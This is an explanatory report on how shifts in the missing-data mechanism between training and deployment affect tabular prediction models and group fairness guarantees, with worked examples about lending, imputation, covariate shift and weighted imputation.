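# Missingness shift in tabular machine learning and its effect on fairness guarantees

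## What are missing data, imputation and group fairness?

Tabular machine learning fits a predictive model to a table in which each row describes a person or a case and each column an attribute. Lenders use such models to score credit applications, and hospitals use them to estimate clinical risk. The tables usually have gaps. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the reasons: sensors fail, organisations merge databases with different columns, poll respondents skip sensitive questions, and clinicians cannot take some measurements from patients in a critical state. Gaps can occur both in the training data and in the new rows to which the model is applied. If the gaps in the new rows fall in different places or arise for different reasons, which researchers call missingness shift, the model's errors may grow more for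 some groups of people than for others. The terms used to describe this problem come from the statistics of missing data and the study of algorithmic fairness.

### A table with gaps

The following invented table describes five past borrowers, with amounts in thousands of dollars. "NA" marks a missing value.

| Borrower | Age | Income | Debt | Indicators (age, income, debt) | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
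| A | 34 | 52 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| B | 61 | NA | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| C | 27 | 31 | NA | 0, 0, 1 | no |
| D | 45 | NA | NA | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
| E | 39 | 40 | 12 | 0, 0, 0 | no |

In this report, a value is missing if it exists but is unknown, like borrower B's income, which the lender does not know. This excludes cells to which no value could apply. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024) also describes hidden missing values, which look like ordinary entries in a table. For example, a form may preselect "AL" for Alabama and the applicant may never change it.

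A missingness indicator is a variable that equals 1 where a value is missing and 0 where it is present, though some of the statistical literature uses the opposite coding. A row's missingness pattern is the set of columns missing in it, such as income for B, or income and debt for D. Three columns allow eight patterns, but thirty allow more than a billion, so a realistic training table with that many columns contains only a small fraction of the possible patterns.

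### Why values go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The answer depends on the missingness mechanism, the rule that determines which values go missing. If X is the complete row, including unrecorded values, and M indicates which values are missing, the mechanism is the conditional probability P(M = m | X = x). Statisticians sort mechanisms into three classes.

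Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability of a missingness pattern does not depend on the row's values: P(M = m | X = x) = P(M = m). For example, incomes are MCAR if a faulty file import deletes them for one applicant in ten, regardless of who the applicant is.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the probability of each missingness pattern m depends only on the values that remain visible: P(M = m | X = x) = P(M = m | X_obs = x_obs), where x_obs holds the entries that m leaves in place. For example, income is MAR if applicants over 60 leave it blank 30% of the time and younger applicants 10% of the time, the lender always knows their age, and the blanks are unrelated to income among people of the same age. Despite the name, this kind of missingness can be highly systematic.

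Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that a value is missing depends on the unseen values even after accounting for the visible ones. For example, income is MNAR if applicants who earn less than $30,000 skip the income question 40% of the time and everyone else skips it 5% of the time, even among people of the same age and with the same debts.

The class a missingness mechanism belongs to depends partly on what the table records. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, by van Buuren, gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The data are MAR if someone recorded the surface and failures are otherwise random. Similarly, a lender may receive applications from a broker who serves mostly low earners and seldom asks about income. The missing incomes may be MAR if the table has a column for the broker, but are probably MNAR otherwise.

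Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that Rubin's original paper did not mention MCAR and defined MAR only for the missingness pattern that occurred in the observed data. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could occur. A deployed model needs this stronger version because it will receive rows and patterns that were not in its training data. The classical definitions also give the outcome no special role, as Josse and colleagues observe, though the outcome matters a good deal for prediction. For example, if people who later default are more likely to leave income blank, a blank income field helps predict default.

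An analyst can sometimes rule out MCAR, for instance by finding that older applicants leave more blanks, but in general cannot tell MAR from MNAR using the observed data. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants with the same age and debts, 60 report a high income, 20 report a low income and 20 leave the field blank. Either mechanism could produce exactly these responses. If everyone skips the question at a rate of 20%, the blanks hide 15 high earners and 5 low earners, and the data are MAR. If half of the low earners and none of the high earners skip it, all 20 blanks belong to low earners, and the data are MNAR.

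*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for any fitted MNAR model, there is an MAR model that fits the observed data equally well. The proof splits the MNAR model into the frequency of each pattern, the distribution of the visible values within each pattern, and the distribution of the hidden values given the visible ones. The data constrain only the first two parts, so replacing the third with the version that MAR implies leaves the fit unchanged, though it generally changes the predictions for the hidden values. A statistician can still test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the result depends on that model's untestable assumptions.

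### Filling the gaps, then predicting

The simplest way to handle missing values is listwise deletion, which discards every row that has one. Deletion shrinks the training data and can bias it, and it cannot be used when a new applicant with a blank field needs a decision. Most practitioners who build predictive models therefore use imputation, which fills each gap with a constant or an estimate, and pass the completed row to a model.

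The observed incomes in the loan table are 52, 31 and 40, so median imputation gives B and D an income of 40. Regression imputation uses the rows with known incomes to fit an equation that predicts income from the other columns, then applies it to B's age and debt. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can replace the equation. When several columns have gaps, programs such as missForest start with rough fills, then cycle through the columns, re-estimating the missing values in each from all the others. The imputer learns its medians or equations from the training data, then uses them to fill gaps in new rows. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) follows this practice in its experiments.

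When each gap is filled with a single value, the analysis treats that value as if it had been recorded. Multiple imputation instead draws several plausible values for each gap from an estimated distribution, creating several completed tables. The analyst runs the analysis on each table and combines the results. The way gaps are filled can matter a lot when the aim is to estimate a quantity. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (Näf, 2026) simulates 5,000 pairs of correlated variables, deletes about half the values of one variable completely at random, and estimates a slope whose true value is 1. The estimate is about 1.5 when the gaps are filled with regression predictions, because the filled points all lie on a line without the natural scatter. It is about 1.03 when the fills are drawn from a distribution around that line.

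Filling gaps with a constant such as the mean distorts parameter estimates, but it can still lead to the best achievable predictions. Josse and colleagues proved this for cases with enough data, a sufficiently flexible model and missingness that is not informative. Later theory, which Le Morvan and Varoquaux summarise, extends the result to all missingness mechanisms and almost all deterministic ways of filling gaps. This works because a flexible model can treat the fill value as a code for "missing" and learn how that code relates to the outcome in its training data.

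Practitioners can also make the code explicit by adding the indicators as extra input columns, so that the model receives an income of 40 together with a flag marking it as a fill. Le Morvan and Varoquaux compared 26 combinations of imputer, predictive model and indicators on 19 datasets, after deleting 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. Better imputers tended to improve predictions, but the effect shrank when the model had indicators and was barely noticeable for XGBoost, a popular method that builds many decision trees in sequence. Indicators helped even though the deletions carried no information. In these experiments, missingness worked the same way in training and test data. *Imputation of missing values*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, now recommends that users whose goal is prediction start with a simple fill, add indicators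 and prefer a flexible model.

Some models skip imputation. At each split of a tree, XGBoost can send rows with a missing value left, right or into a separate branch, whichever reduces the training error most. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a neural network, pretrained on synthetic tables, that attaches an indicator to each missing cell before processing the row. How both models treat missing values still depends on the user's training table.

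### Measuring fairness between groups

Group fairness metrics compare a model's decisions across groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Individual fairness, by contrast, requires that similar people receive similar decisions. The next table, also invented, shows what a model would have decided for 200 past borrowers whose repayment record the lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
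|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 54 | 40 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 6 | 10 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 6 | 5 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 34 | 45 |
| All borrowers | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 60% for group A and 45% for group B. The selection rate difference is 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Demographic parity requires the difference to be zero.

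That ratio falls below the threshold in the American four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule governs employment, not lending, but Raghavan and Kim (2024) describe how computer scientists and practitioners have adopted it as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. Its legal standing is in doubt because, according to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind interpretive portions of the guidelines that contain the rule, and the regulatory agenda projected final action for November 2026.

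Unlike the selection rate, the true positive rate takes account of who repays. It is the share of truly positive cases, here borrowers who repaid, that the model classifies as positive. Group A's rate is 54/60, or 90%, and group B's is 40/50, or 80%, so the true positive rate gap is 10 points. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) calls a gap of zero by its usual name, equality of opportunity. The false positive rate is the share of borrowers who defaulted that the model classifies as positive, which is 6/40, or 15%, for group A and 5/50, or 10%, for group B. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across the groups. The model does not meet that standard, since the true positive rates differ by 10 points and the false positive rates by 5.

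A model can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. A perfect model would approve the 60 borrowers in group A and the 50 in group B who repaid. It would satisfy equalized odds but still have a selection rate difference of 10 percentage points, because repayment rates differ between the groups. Anyone who claims that a model is fair therefore has to say which metric they used.

### What a fairness guarantee can mean

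The weakest kind of fairness guarantee is a disparity measured on a test set, meaning rows held back from training. The 10-point gap above is an example. It comes from only 60 repaying borrowers in one group and 50 in the other, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points.

A developer can also enforce a limit during training, by minimising prediction error subject to a constraint such as a true positive rate gap of at most 5 points between groups on the training rows. Arif Khan and colleagues summarise work by Jeong and colleagues, who built fairness into the training of a decision tree that handles missing values by splitting only on observed ones. A model that meets the limit in training may still exceed it somewhat on new rows, because they are a different sample.

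In the strongest sense, a fairness guarantee is a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, the gap in the whole population is at most ε. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value, gives a simple bound for the invented loan data. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it allows an error of about 19 points in group A's true positive rate and 21 points in group B's, so it proves only that the population gap is at most 50 points. With a hundred times as many borrowers and the same measured rates, the limit falls to about 14 points. The proof assumes that the test rows are independent draws from the population the bound describes and were not used in training.

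All of these statements concern a particular data distribution, whether the one behind the test set, the one behind the training set, or the one named in the theorem. When a table has missing values, that distribution covers the missingness indicators as well as the applicants' true attributes, groups and outcomes. If a lender redesigns its form and different people leave income blank, the distribution changes, even if the same people apply and the same people repay. The measured gap of 10 points and any bound proved from it describe decisions made under the old form.

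## What is missingness shift, and is it a kind of covariate shift?

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider whose electronic records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Federal data put the true share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably received their doses elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, so the provider had no record of them. If 80% of the tested adults were vaccinated, about two thirds of those not listed as vaccinated had in fact been vaccinated.

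Suppose the provider adds a question about vaccination to its intake form. The share of patients with a tag would jump, although nobody's health had changed. A patient without a tag would now probably be unvaccinated, and a model trained on the old records would misestimate that patient's risk.

### The definition

Missingness shift is a difference in the missingness mechanism between the source, which is the data used to train a model, and the target, which is the data it receives in deployment. With P_s and P_t for probabilities in the source and the target, Zhou and colleagues define it by two conditions:

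P_s(X, Y) = P_t(X, Y)

P_s(M | ·) ≠ P_t(M | ·)

X is the complete row, and M marks which values are missing. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, define a missingness shift as P_s(M = m | X) ≠ P_t(M = m | X) for at least one missingness pattern m, where P_s and P_t are the source and target distributions. They state the assumption of a stable population separately, which is useful because in practice the population often changes as well.

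A missingness shift is a change in the mechanism that makes values missing, and the share of missing values can change without one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of data missing at random, that applicants over 60 leave income blank 30% of the time and younger applicants 10% of the time. If the share of applicants over 60 grows from 20% to 50%, the share of blank incomes rises from 14% to 20%. This is not a missingness shift, because each group still leaves income blank at the same rate. Conversely, a missingness shift occurs if a lender redesigns its form and different kinds of applicants then leave income blank. If the share of blanks stays at 20%, counting them would not reveal the shift.

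### Why missingness changes

Some shifts come from a change in reporting rules. When payments on American federal student loans resumed in 2023, the government gave borrowers a one-year "on-ramp" during which missed payments were not reported to credit bureaus. According to Axios' *Record-breaking share of student loans marked delinquent, report says* (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 16% of balances were at least 90 days past due by the end of 2024, before official data could show it. The on-ramp expired in October 2024, and the New York Fed (2025) reports that delinquencies began to appear on credit reports in the first quarter of 2025. Its official rate at which student debt became seriously delinquent rose from 0.80% in the first quarter of 2024 to 8.04% a year later. Repayment itself may have worsened over that year, so the increase does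 not isolate the effect of the reporting rule. Still, a student loan record with no missed payments was much weaker evidence of on-time repayment in 2024 than in 2025.

In medicine, missingness often depends on what a test costs and on who decides to order it. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which is expensive, so doctors order it only when they see a reason to. If scans become cheaper or a guideline changes, more patients get one, and a missing scan no longer implies what it did. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adds medical training, policy and insurance incentives to these influences. It uses the term "clinical presence" for which measurements staff take and when. Clinical presence can vary within a single hospital. In an intensive care database of 31,692 patients and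 21 laboratory tests, patients admitted at weekends who went on to do well had fewer types of test in their first day than similar patients admitted on weekdays.

Differences between hospitals can be large. Stokes, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness*, compared 57 columns of eICU, a database of American intensive care units, in two regions:

| | South | Northeast |
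|---|---|---|
| Average share of values missing | nearly 18% | about 13% |
| Columns with no missing values | fewer than 5 | more than 30 |

The averages are only about five points apart, but the two regions have gaps in very different places. Stokes and colleagues attribute this at least partly to policy and procedure. Hospitals in the two regions also treat different patients, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is missingness shift in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem when testing their methods on two eICU hospitals, and they leave finding real datasets in which mostly the missingness changes to future work.

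Developers can cause missingness shift themselves. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) points out that a research team may fill gaps in its development data with measurements that will not be available in deployment. The model is then trained on more complete data than it will later receive.

A model can also change the data it receives. In *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, Groenwold (2020) considers a model that predicts cardiovascular risk for a family doctor's patients. Doctors tend not to measure cholesterol in patients they consider healthy, so a missing value indicates low risk, and a model with a missingness indicator can use that. Once doctors learn that cholesterol matters to the prediction, they may start measuring it in other patients, so that a missing value no longer indicates low risk. Groenwold considers this more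 likely with a printed score chart, which lists its predictors, than with software that runs in the background and flags high-risk patients.

He illustrated the effect with 20,000 simulated patients, about half of whom lacked the measurement, mostly those at lower risk. The model filled the gaps with the mean and included an indicator for missingness. When he compared patients with the disease to patients without it, the model gave the patient with the disease a higher risk in about 70% of pairs. This fell to 54% (guessing would give 50%) in new patients who were missing a random half of the measurements, even though the missing rate was about the same. When every new patient had the measurement, the figure was 66%, but the predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

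People may also withhold information. Stokes and colleagues mention income surveys, in which people with very high or very low incomes may be the ones who do not answer. A lender could unintentionally encourage this if applicants discover that a blank income field hurts their application less than a low income. Low earners would then have a reason to leave the field blank, and they might start only after the model is in use.

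### What covariate shift would mean

*Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) gives the standard definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs differs between training and deployment, P_s(x) ≠ P_t(x), but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same, P_s(y | x) = P_t(y | x). For example, a lender that advertises at universities will receive younger applicants, but a 25-year-old with a certain income and debt may be just as likely to repay as before. If P(y | x) itself changes, researchers call this concept shift.

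Under covariate shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome in the training data still holds in deployment, so a developer may need to fit it more carefully in some regions but does not have to learn a new one. Under concept shift, that relationship changes. Even a model that learned the original relationship perfectly gives wrong answers in deployment, and a developer generally cannot correct it using unlabelled deployment data alone.

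Whether missingness shift is covariate shift depends on what counts as an input. If the inputs were the complete rows X, there would be no shift, because P(X, Y) is the same in source and target. But a deployed model receives only the recorded values, sometimes with indicators that show which values are missing. An invented example shows how the answer varies with the choice of inputs.

Let X be 1 if an applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, with each value equally likely. Applicants with a steady job repay with probability 0.8, and the others repay with probability 0.2. The job field is the model's only input. It is missing completely at random (MCAR) for 20% of applicants in the source data.

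| How the table records a gap | Missingness in the target | Input | P(repays) in source | P(repays) in target | Covariate shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as missing | MCAR, 60% | missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| Marked as missing | only X = 0 goes missing | missing | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |
| Recorded as 0 | MCAR, 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.425 | no |

When missing values are marked and occur at random, applicants with a missing value are a random sample of all applicants, so half of them repay whether the missing rate is 20% or 60%. Applicants with a visible 1 still repay 80% of the time, and those with a visible 0 still repay 20% of the time. The target has more missing values and fewer visible ones, so only P(x) changes.

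This no longer holds if only applicants without a steady job leave the field blank in the target. Everyone with a missing value then has X = 0 and repays with probability 0.2. A model trained on the source would still predict 0.5, overestimating their chance of repaying by 30 percentage points. If 40% of applicants without a steady job leave the field blank, the overall missing rate is 20%, the same as in the source.

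If the table records gaps as 0, the model cannot distinguish an applicant without a steady job from one whose answer is missing. In the source, 50% of applicants truly have X = 0 and another 10% have X = 1 but a missing value. The probability of repayment given a recorded 0 is therefore (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.30. If the missing rate rises to 60%, the second group grows to 30% of applicants, and the probability rises to (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.425, even though the gaps are still completely random.

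This explains why authors classify missingness shift differently. Zhou and colleagues call it covariate shift under certain conditions, while Jeanselme and colleagues describe clinical presence shift as generally a combination of covariate and concept shift. Jeanselme and colleagues allow missingness to depend on unrecorded values, which Zhou and colleagues rule out in the result that follows.

### When the best prediction stays the same

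Zhou and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives conditions under which missingness shift is covariate shift. The model must receive both the recorded values and the missingness indicators. Missingness must also be either independent of the data or dependent only on columns that are never missing, such as an age that every applicant must give. Then the distribution of the label given the model's inputs is the same in the source and target data, or P_s(Y | x_obs, m) = P_t(Y | x_obs, m).

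The proof is short. Let x_c be the columns that are always complete and x_mis the hidden values. The probability of seeing an outcome y together with the visible values and the pattern m is a sum over everything the hidden values could be:

P(y, x_obs, m) = Σ P(m | x_c) P(y, x_obs, x_mis) = P(m | x_c) Σ P(y, x_obs, x_mis)

The factor P(m | x_c) moves outside the sum because it does not depend on the hidden values. Dividing this expression by its total over all outcomes gives the probability of y given the inputs. The total contains the same factor, so it cancels. The result depends only on P(X, Y), which is the same in the source and the target.

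Rockenschaub and colleagues extended this to missingness that depends on values visible in some rows and missing in others. Suppose applicants leave income blank at random, and the form asks about debt only if the applicant has entered an income below $50,000. Whether debt is missing depends on income, which is itself sometimes missing, so Proposition 1 does not cover this case. But the probability of each missingness pattern depends only on values visible in that pattern, so the data are missing at random. Rockenschaub and colleagues call a missingness shift ignorable if the data are missing at random in both the source and the target.

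Their Theorem 1 concerns the Bayes predictor, which is the best possible prediction from what is observed, including which values are missing. They assume that the outcome is a function f of the complete row plus noise that averages zero whatever is observed, and that the outcome does not itself affect missingness. The Bayes predictor for pattern m is then an average of f over the possible hidden values:

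f_m(x_obs) = ∫ f(x_obs, x_mis) p(x_mis | x_obs, M = m) dx_mis

A missingness shift leaves f alone, so it can alter the prediction only through the probabilities of the hidden values. By Bayes' rule, these are

p(x_mis | x_obs, M = m) = p(x_mis | x_obs) × p(m | x_obs, x_mis) / p(m | x_obs)

If missingness depends only on visible values, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so the missingness mechanism cancels. The Bayes predictor is therefore the same in source and target under any ignorable shift. If the shift is not ignorable, the fraction weights some hidden values more than others, and the predictors generally differ. In the job example, when the value is missing in the target, all the weight is on X = 0.

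Some non-ignorable shifts do no harm. Suppose applicants without a steady job leave the field blank 40% of the time and those with one 10% of the time, and a simpler form then halves both rates. Both before and after the change, 80% of the applicants who leave the field blank have no steady job, and 32% repay. The missingness depends on the hidden value in both source and target, yet the best prediction does not change. Stokes and colleagues state without qualification that a change in an MNAR mechanism changes the outcome's distribution given the observed data. That is too strong as a universal rule, though the exceptions need a special structure. When only one column can go missing, it is enough for the missingness rates to change in the same proportion for every hidden value.

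Catoire and colleagues describe a broader condition. They distinguish between predicting P(Y | x_obs), which uses only the visible values, and predicting P(Y | x_obs, m), which also uses the missingness pattern. The two are equal if the pattern adds no information about the outcome once the visible values are known. If this holds in both source and target, both quantities depend only on P(X, Y), and the shift is covariate shift. This can happen even with MNAR data. For example, people with unusual middle names may tend to leave that field blank. If middle names are unrelated to repayment, the missingness depends on the hidden value but does not affect the best prediction.

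A developer who expects a harmful shift could try to estimate P(Y | x_obs), ignoring the missingness pattern. Catoire and colleagues note that missingness shift does not affect this prediction if it is correct. However, estimating it generally requires stronger assumptions, because it involves people whose values were hidden, and the data never show those values together with their outcomes. It can also be a poor prediction for the people it concerns. In the job example, it is 0.5 for anyone with a missing value, even in the target, where only 20% of such applicants repay.

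Accuracy can change even when the Bayes predictor does not. Suppose the gaps in the job example are marked and fall at random. The best prediction then has an expected squared error of 0.16 when the job field is visible and 0.25 when it is missing. If the missing rate rises from 20% to 60%, the average error rises from 0.178 to 0.214 because the best possible model has less information. Rockenschaub and colleagues' simulations agreed with the theorem for the exact Bayes predictor, although the models they trained were less reliable.

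### When missingness depends on the outcome

Missingness can depend on the outcome the model predicts as well as on the inputs. Catoire and colleagues give the example of an emergency department that wants to predict severe brain injury, partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so an injury is more likely when the answer is missing than when any answer is recorded.

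Missingness that depends on the label changes the best prediction even for rows without gaps, whereas missingness that depends only on the inputs does not. Suppose that in the job example the lender trains a model on applications in which everyone answered, then makes the question optional. Whether or not they have a steady job, people who will later default skip the question 40% of the time, and people who will repay skip it 10% of the time. Only 20% of the applicants with a missing value repay. Those who answer are now more likely to repay than applicants overall, so the probability of repayment rises from 0.8 to 0.857 for applicants who report a steady job and from 0.2 to 0.273 for those who report none.

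Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude in their Corollary 1 that if missingness in the target depends on the outcome even after accounting for X, and the mechanism differs from the one in the source, the shift cannot be ignorable. An unrecorded cause of both the missingness and the outcome has the same effect. Groenwold's simulation contained such a cause, which is why his model overestimated risk even for patients with complete data.

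The corollary does not apply if the outcome affects missingness only in the source. Suppose the lender reverses the order, training while the question is optional and then making it compulsory. The training data still contain the outcome of every applicant, including those who skipped the question, so the lender can correct for the selection. An imputation model that uses the outcome to fill the gaps can recover the right figures of 0.8 and 0.2. A model fitted only for the best prediction in the source would keep 0.857 and 0.273.

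Using the outcome to impute missing values is risky if values will also be missing in deployment, because outcomes are known in the training data but not when the model makes a prediction. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that this difference creates an artificial shift between source and target even if the true missingness mechanism stays the same.

### What hidden gaps can cost

Proposition 1 requires missingness indicators, which many tables do not have. In the vaccination example, a patient without a tag may be unvaccinated, or the provider may not know. Survey researchers call this underreporting. A person who answers "no" to a question about drug use may or may not be telling the truth, while a "yes" is usually reliable. Zhou and colleagues study the simplest version, in which each value in a column has the same chance of being replaced by 0, independently of everything else, and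 that chance differs between source and target.

Even such random gaps change the best model. Zhou and colleagues show that, in a suitably rescaled linear regression, the gaps act like a penalty on large coefficients, in proportion to m / (1 − m), where m is the column's missing rate. This factor is 0.25 when m is 20% and 1.5 when m is 60%, so coefficients fitted to the first table are wrong for the second.

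Two of their examples show how much error this can cause. In the first, a table contains the same quantity Z in two columns, and the outcome is Z plus noise. In the source, the first column is missing at a rate of 1 − ε and the second at a rate of ε, where ε is small. In the target, the rates are reversed, as might happen if staff switched from one field of a form to another. The best linear model for the source relies almost entirely on the second column, which in the target is nearly always missing and so recorded as 0. As ε approaches zero, the model's squared error in the target approaches the variance of the outcome, which is the error of always guessing the mean. If Z and the noise both have variance 1 and ε is 0.1, their formulas give an error of 1.73, compared with 1.10 for the best linear model for the target and 2 for guessing the mean.

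In the second example, the source model does worse than guessing. The data follow these equations, in which ν₁, ν₂ and ν_Y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

X₁ = ν₁

X₂ = aX₁ + ν₂

Y = bX₁ + cX₂ + ν_Y

The source data has no missing values, so the best linear model predicts bX₁ + cX₂. In the target data, X₁ is always missing and recorded as 0, so the same model predicts cX₂. Its error is Y − cX₂ = bX₁ + ν_Y, and its mean squared error is b² + 1.

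To compare this with guessing the mean, we substitute X₂ into the equation for Y, which gives Y = (b + ac)ν₁ + cν₂ + ν_Y. The variance of Y is therefore (b + ac)² + c² + 1. If a = −b/c, the first term is zero and the variance is c² + 1.

Zhou and colleagues leave the constants unspecified. With b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3, for example, the unadapted model has an error of 10, while always predicting the mean would give an error of only 2, the variance of the outcome. X₁ raises the outcome directly and lowers it by the same amount through X₂. In the source, the model adds the two effects and they cancel. In the target, it receives only the part that comes through X₂, so nothing offsets it. The ratio of the unadapted model's error to that of predicting the mean is (b² + 1) / (c² + 1), which has no upper limit, so the unadapted model can be arbitrarily worse. The best linear model for the target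 multiplies X₂ by 0.1 instead of 1 and has an error of 1.9.

The second example is extreme, since few real tables contain two effects that cancel so neatly. Still, the examples show that randomly missing values can make a model worse than uninformative.

### Why covariate shift can still do damage

If missingness shift is covariate shift, the Bayes predictor is the same for source and target. A trained model only approximates it, often because the model is misspecified, meaning that this type of model cannot represent the true relationship.

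Stokes and colleagues illustrate this without any missing data. They simulate an outcome whose average at input x is 0.2 + 0.2x − 0.5x², which rises and then falls. The input is centred on 0 in the source and on 1 in the target. This is covariate shift because the curve is the same in both. However, a straight line fitted to the source data has a slope of about 0.2, while one fitted to the target data has a slope of about −0.8. The source line fits the curve reasonably well where most source data lie, but its slope has the wrong sign for the target. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the training rows that resemble the target.

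Missing values make misspecification more likely because they complicate the relationship a model must represent. Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₂, where X₂ is exp(X₁) plus noise. A linear model predicts the outcome perfectly when both columns are visible, but when X₂ is missing, the best prediction is X₁ + exp(X₁), which is not linear. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) shows that, even when the inputs are normally distributed and the outcome is linear, the Bayes predictor for d columns combines up to 2^d linear models, one for each missingness pattern.

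A modified version of Zhou and colleagues' second example shows how this affects a shift that satisfies Proposition 1. The values b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3 stay the same, but X₁ now goes missing completely at random, for 20% of rows in the source and 60% in the target, and the model is given a missingness indicator. In both source and target, the best prediction is 3X₁ + X₂ if X₁ is visible and 0.1X₂ if it is missing. An ordinary linear model has only one coefficient for X₂, so the fitted value is a compromise between 1 and 0.1. The indicator does not help, because it only adds a constant.

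| Model, applied to the target | Prediction (X₁ = 0 if missing) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to the source | 1.07X₁ + 0.36X₂ | 2.10 |
| Always guess the mean | 0 | 2.00 |
| Linear model fitted to the target | 0.47X₁ + 0.16X₂ | 1.84 |
| Bayes predictor, the same in source and target | 3X₁ + X₂, or 0.1X₂ if X₁ is missing | 1.54 |

The source model is worse than guessing, even though the gaps are random, the indicator marks each one, and the relationship between inputs and outcome has not changed. With enough training rows of each missingness pattern, a more flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, could avoid the problem by learning to use X₂ differently for each pattern.

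Proposition 1 compares source and target only for inputs that can occur in both. If X₁ is never missing in the source, no training rows show what to predict without it, so neither collecting more source data nor reweighting it can help. Catoire and colleagues warn that even missingness patterns that do occur in the source may be too rare to give stable estimates. Rockenschaub and colleagues similarly warn that models that skip imputation may extrapolate badly to new patterns unless they can share information between patterns.

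With many columns, a moderate change in the missing rate can produce mostly unfamiliar rows. In a table of 20 columns whose values go missing independently 20% of the time, about one row in 10,000 has 12 or more gaps. At a missing rate of 60%, about 60% of rows have that many. The problem also arises when data collection improves. If half of all values are missing in the source data, only about one row in a million is complete, so a hospital that fixes its record-keeping may give the model mostly complete rows when its training data contained none.

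## Why does an imputation model trained on one missingness pattern misjudge another?

When missingness shifts, the imputer may wrongly estimate the values that are now missing, and the predictor, which uses the completed rows, may rely on a relationship between filled values and the outcome that no longer holds. Some developers also let the imputer use the outcome during training, which creates a shift even if missingness stays the same.

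### Learning from the visible values

An imputer learns to predict a column from the rows where its value is visible, then estimates the value in the rows where it is missing. Suppose X₂ is always the square of X₁, and X₂ is visible only when X₁ is 0 or 1. A linear imputer would fit the line X₂ = X₁. Where X₁ is 2 or 3, it would predict 2 and 3, but the true values are 4 and 9. The data are MAR, because missingness depends only on X₁, which is always visible. The line fits the visible data perfectly, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

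In a milder version, X₁ is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. X₂ is missing in 10% of rows where X₁ is 0 or 1, and in 90% of rows where it is 2 or 3. The line that best fits the visible values is X₂ = 2.34X₁ − 0.54. Its mean squared error is 0.74 on the visible values and 2.89 on the missing ones. Developers often test an imputer by hiding some visible values at random and estimating them. Here that test would give 0.74, about a quarter of the error on the missing values.

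Shannon, Liu and Reluga, in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, treat this as covariate shift inside a single table. The rows that have the column act as the source, and the rows that lack it act as the target. For column i, the quantity an imputer g should minimise is its imputation risk, the expected squared error on the missing values:

J_i(g) = E[(g(x_obs) − X_i)² | M_i = 1]

Nobody can compute this directly, because X_i is unknown whenever M_i = 1. But if a value has the same distribution given the visible columns whether or not it is missing, errors on visible values can stand in for errors on missing ones, once they have the right weights:

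J_i(g) = E[w_i(x_obs) (g(x_obs) − X_i)² | M_i = 0]

w_i(x_obs) = p(x_obs | M_i = 1) / p(x_obs | M_i = 0)

The weight is large for rows that resemble those with a gap. In the milder example, 45% of the rows that lack X₂ have X₁ = 3, compared with 5% of the rows that have it, so a row with X₂ present and X₁ = 3 gets a weight of 9. One with X₁ = 0 gets a weight of 1/9. The weighted line is X₂ = 3.66X₁ − 2.51, and its error on the missing values is 0.74 instead of 2.89. The formula requires overlap, meaning that every kind of row with a gap must also occur without one. The first version of the example has no overlap, so no weights could correct the line.

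Shannon and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that imputes one column at a time, as missForest does. For each column, a logistic regression estimates the probability η that the value is visible, given the other columns. The algorithm then weights each visible value by (1 − η)/η when it refits the imputer. It also caps extreme weights so that a few unusual rows do not dominate the fit.

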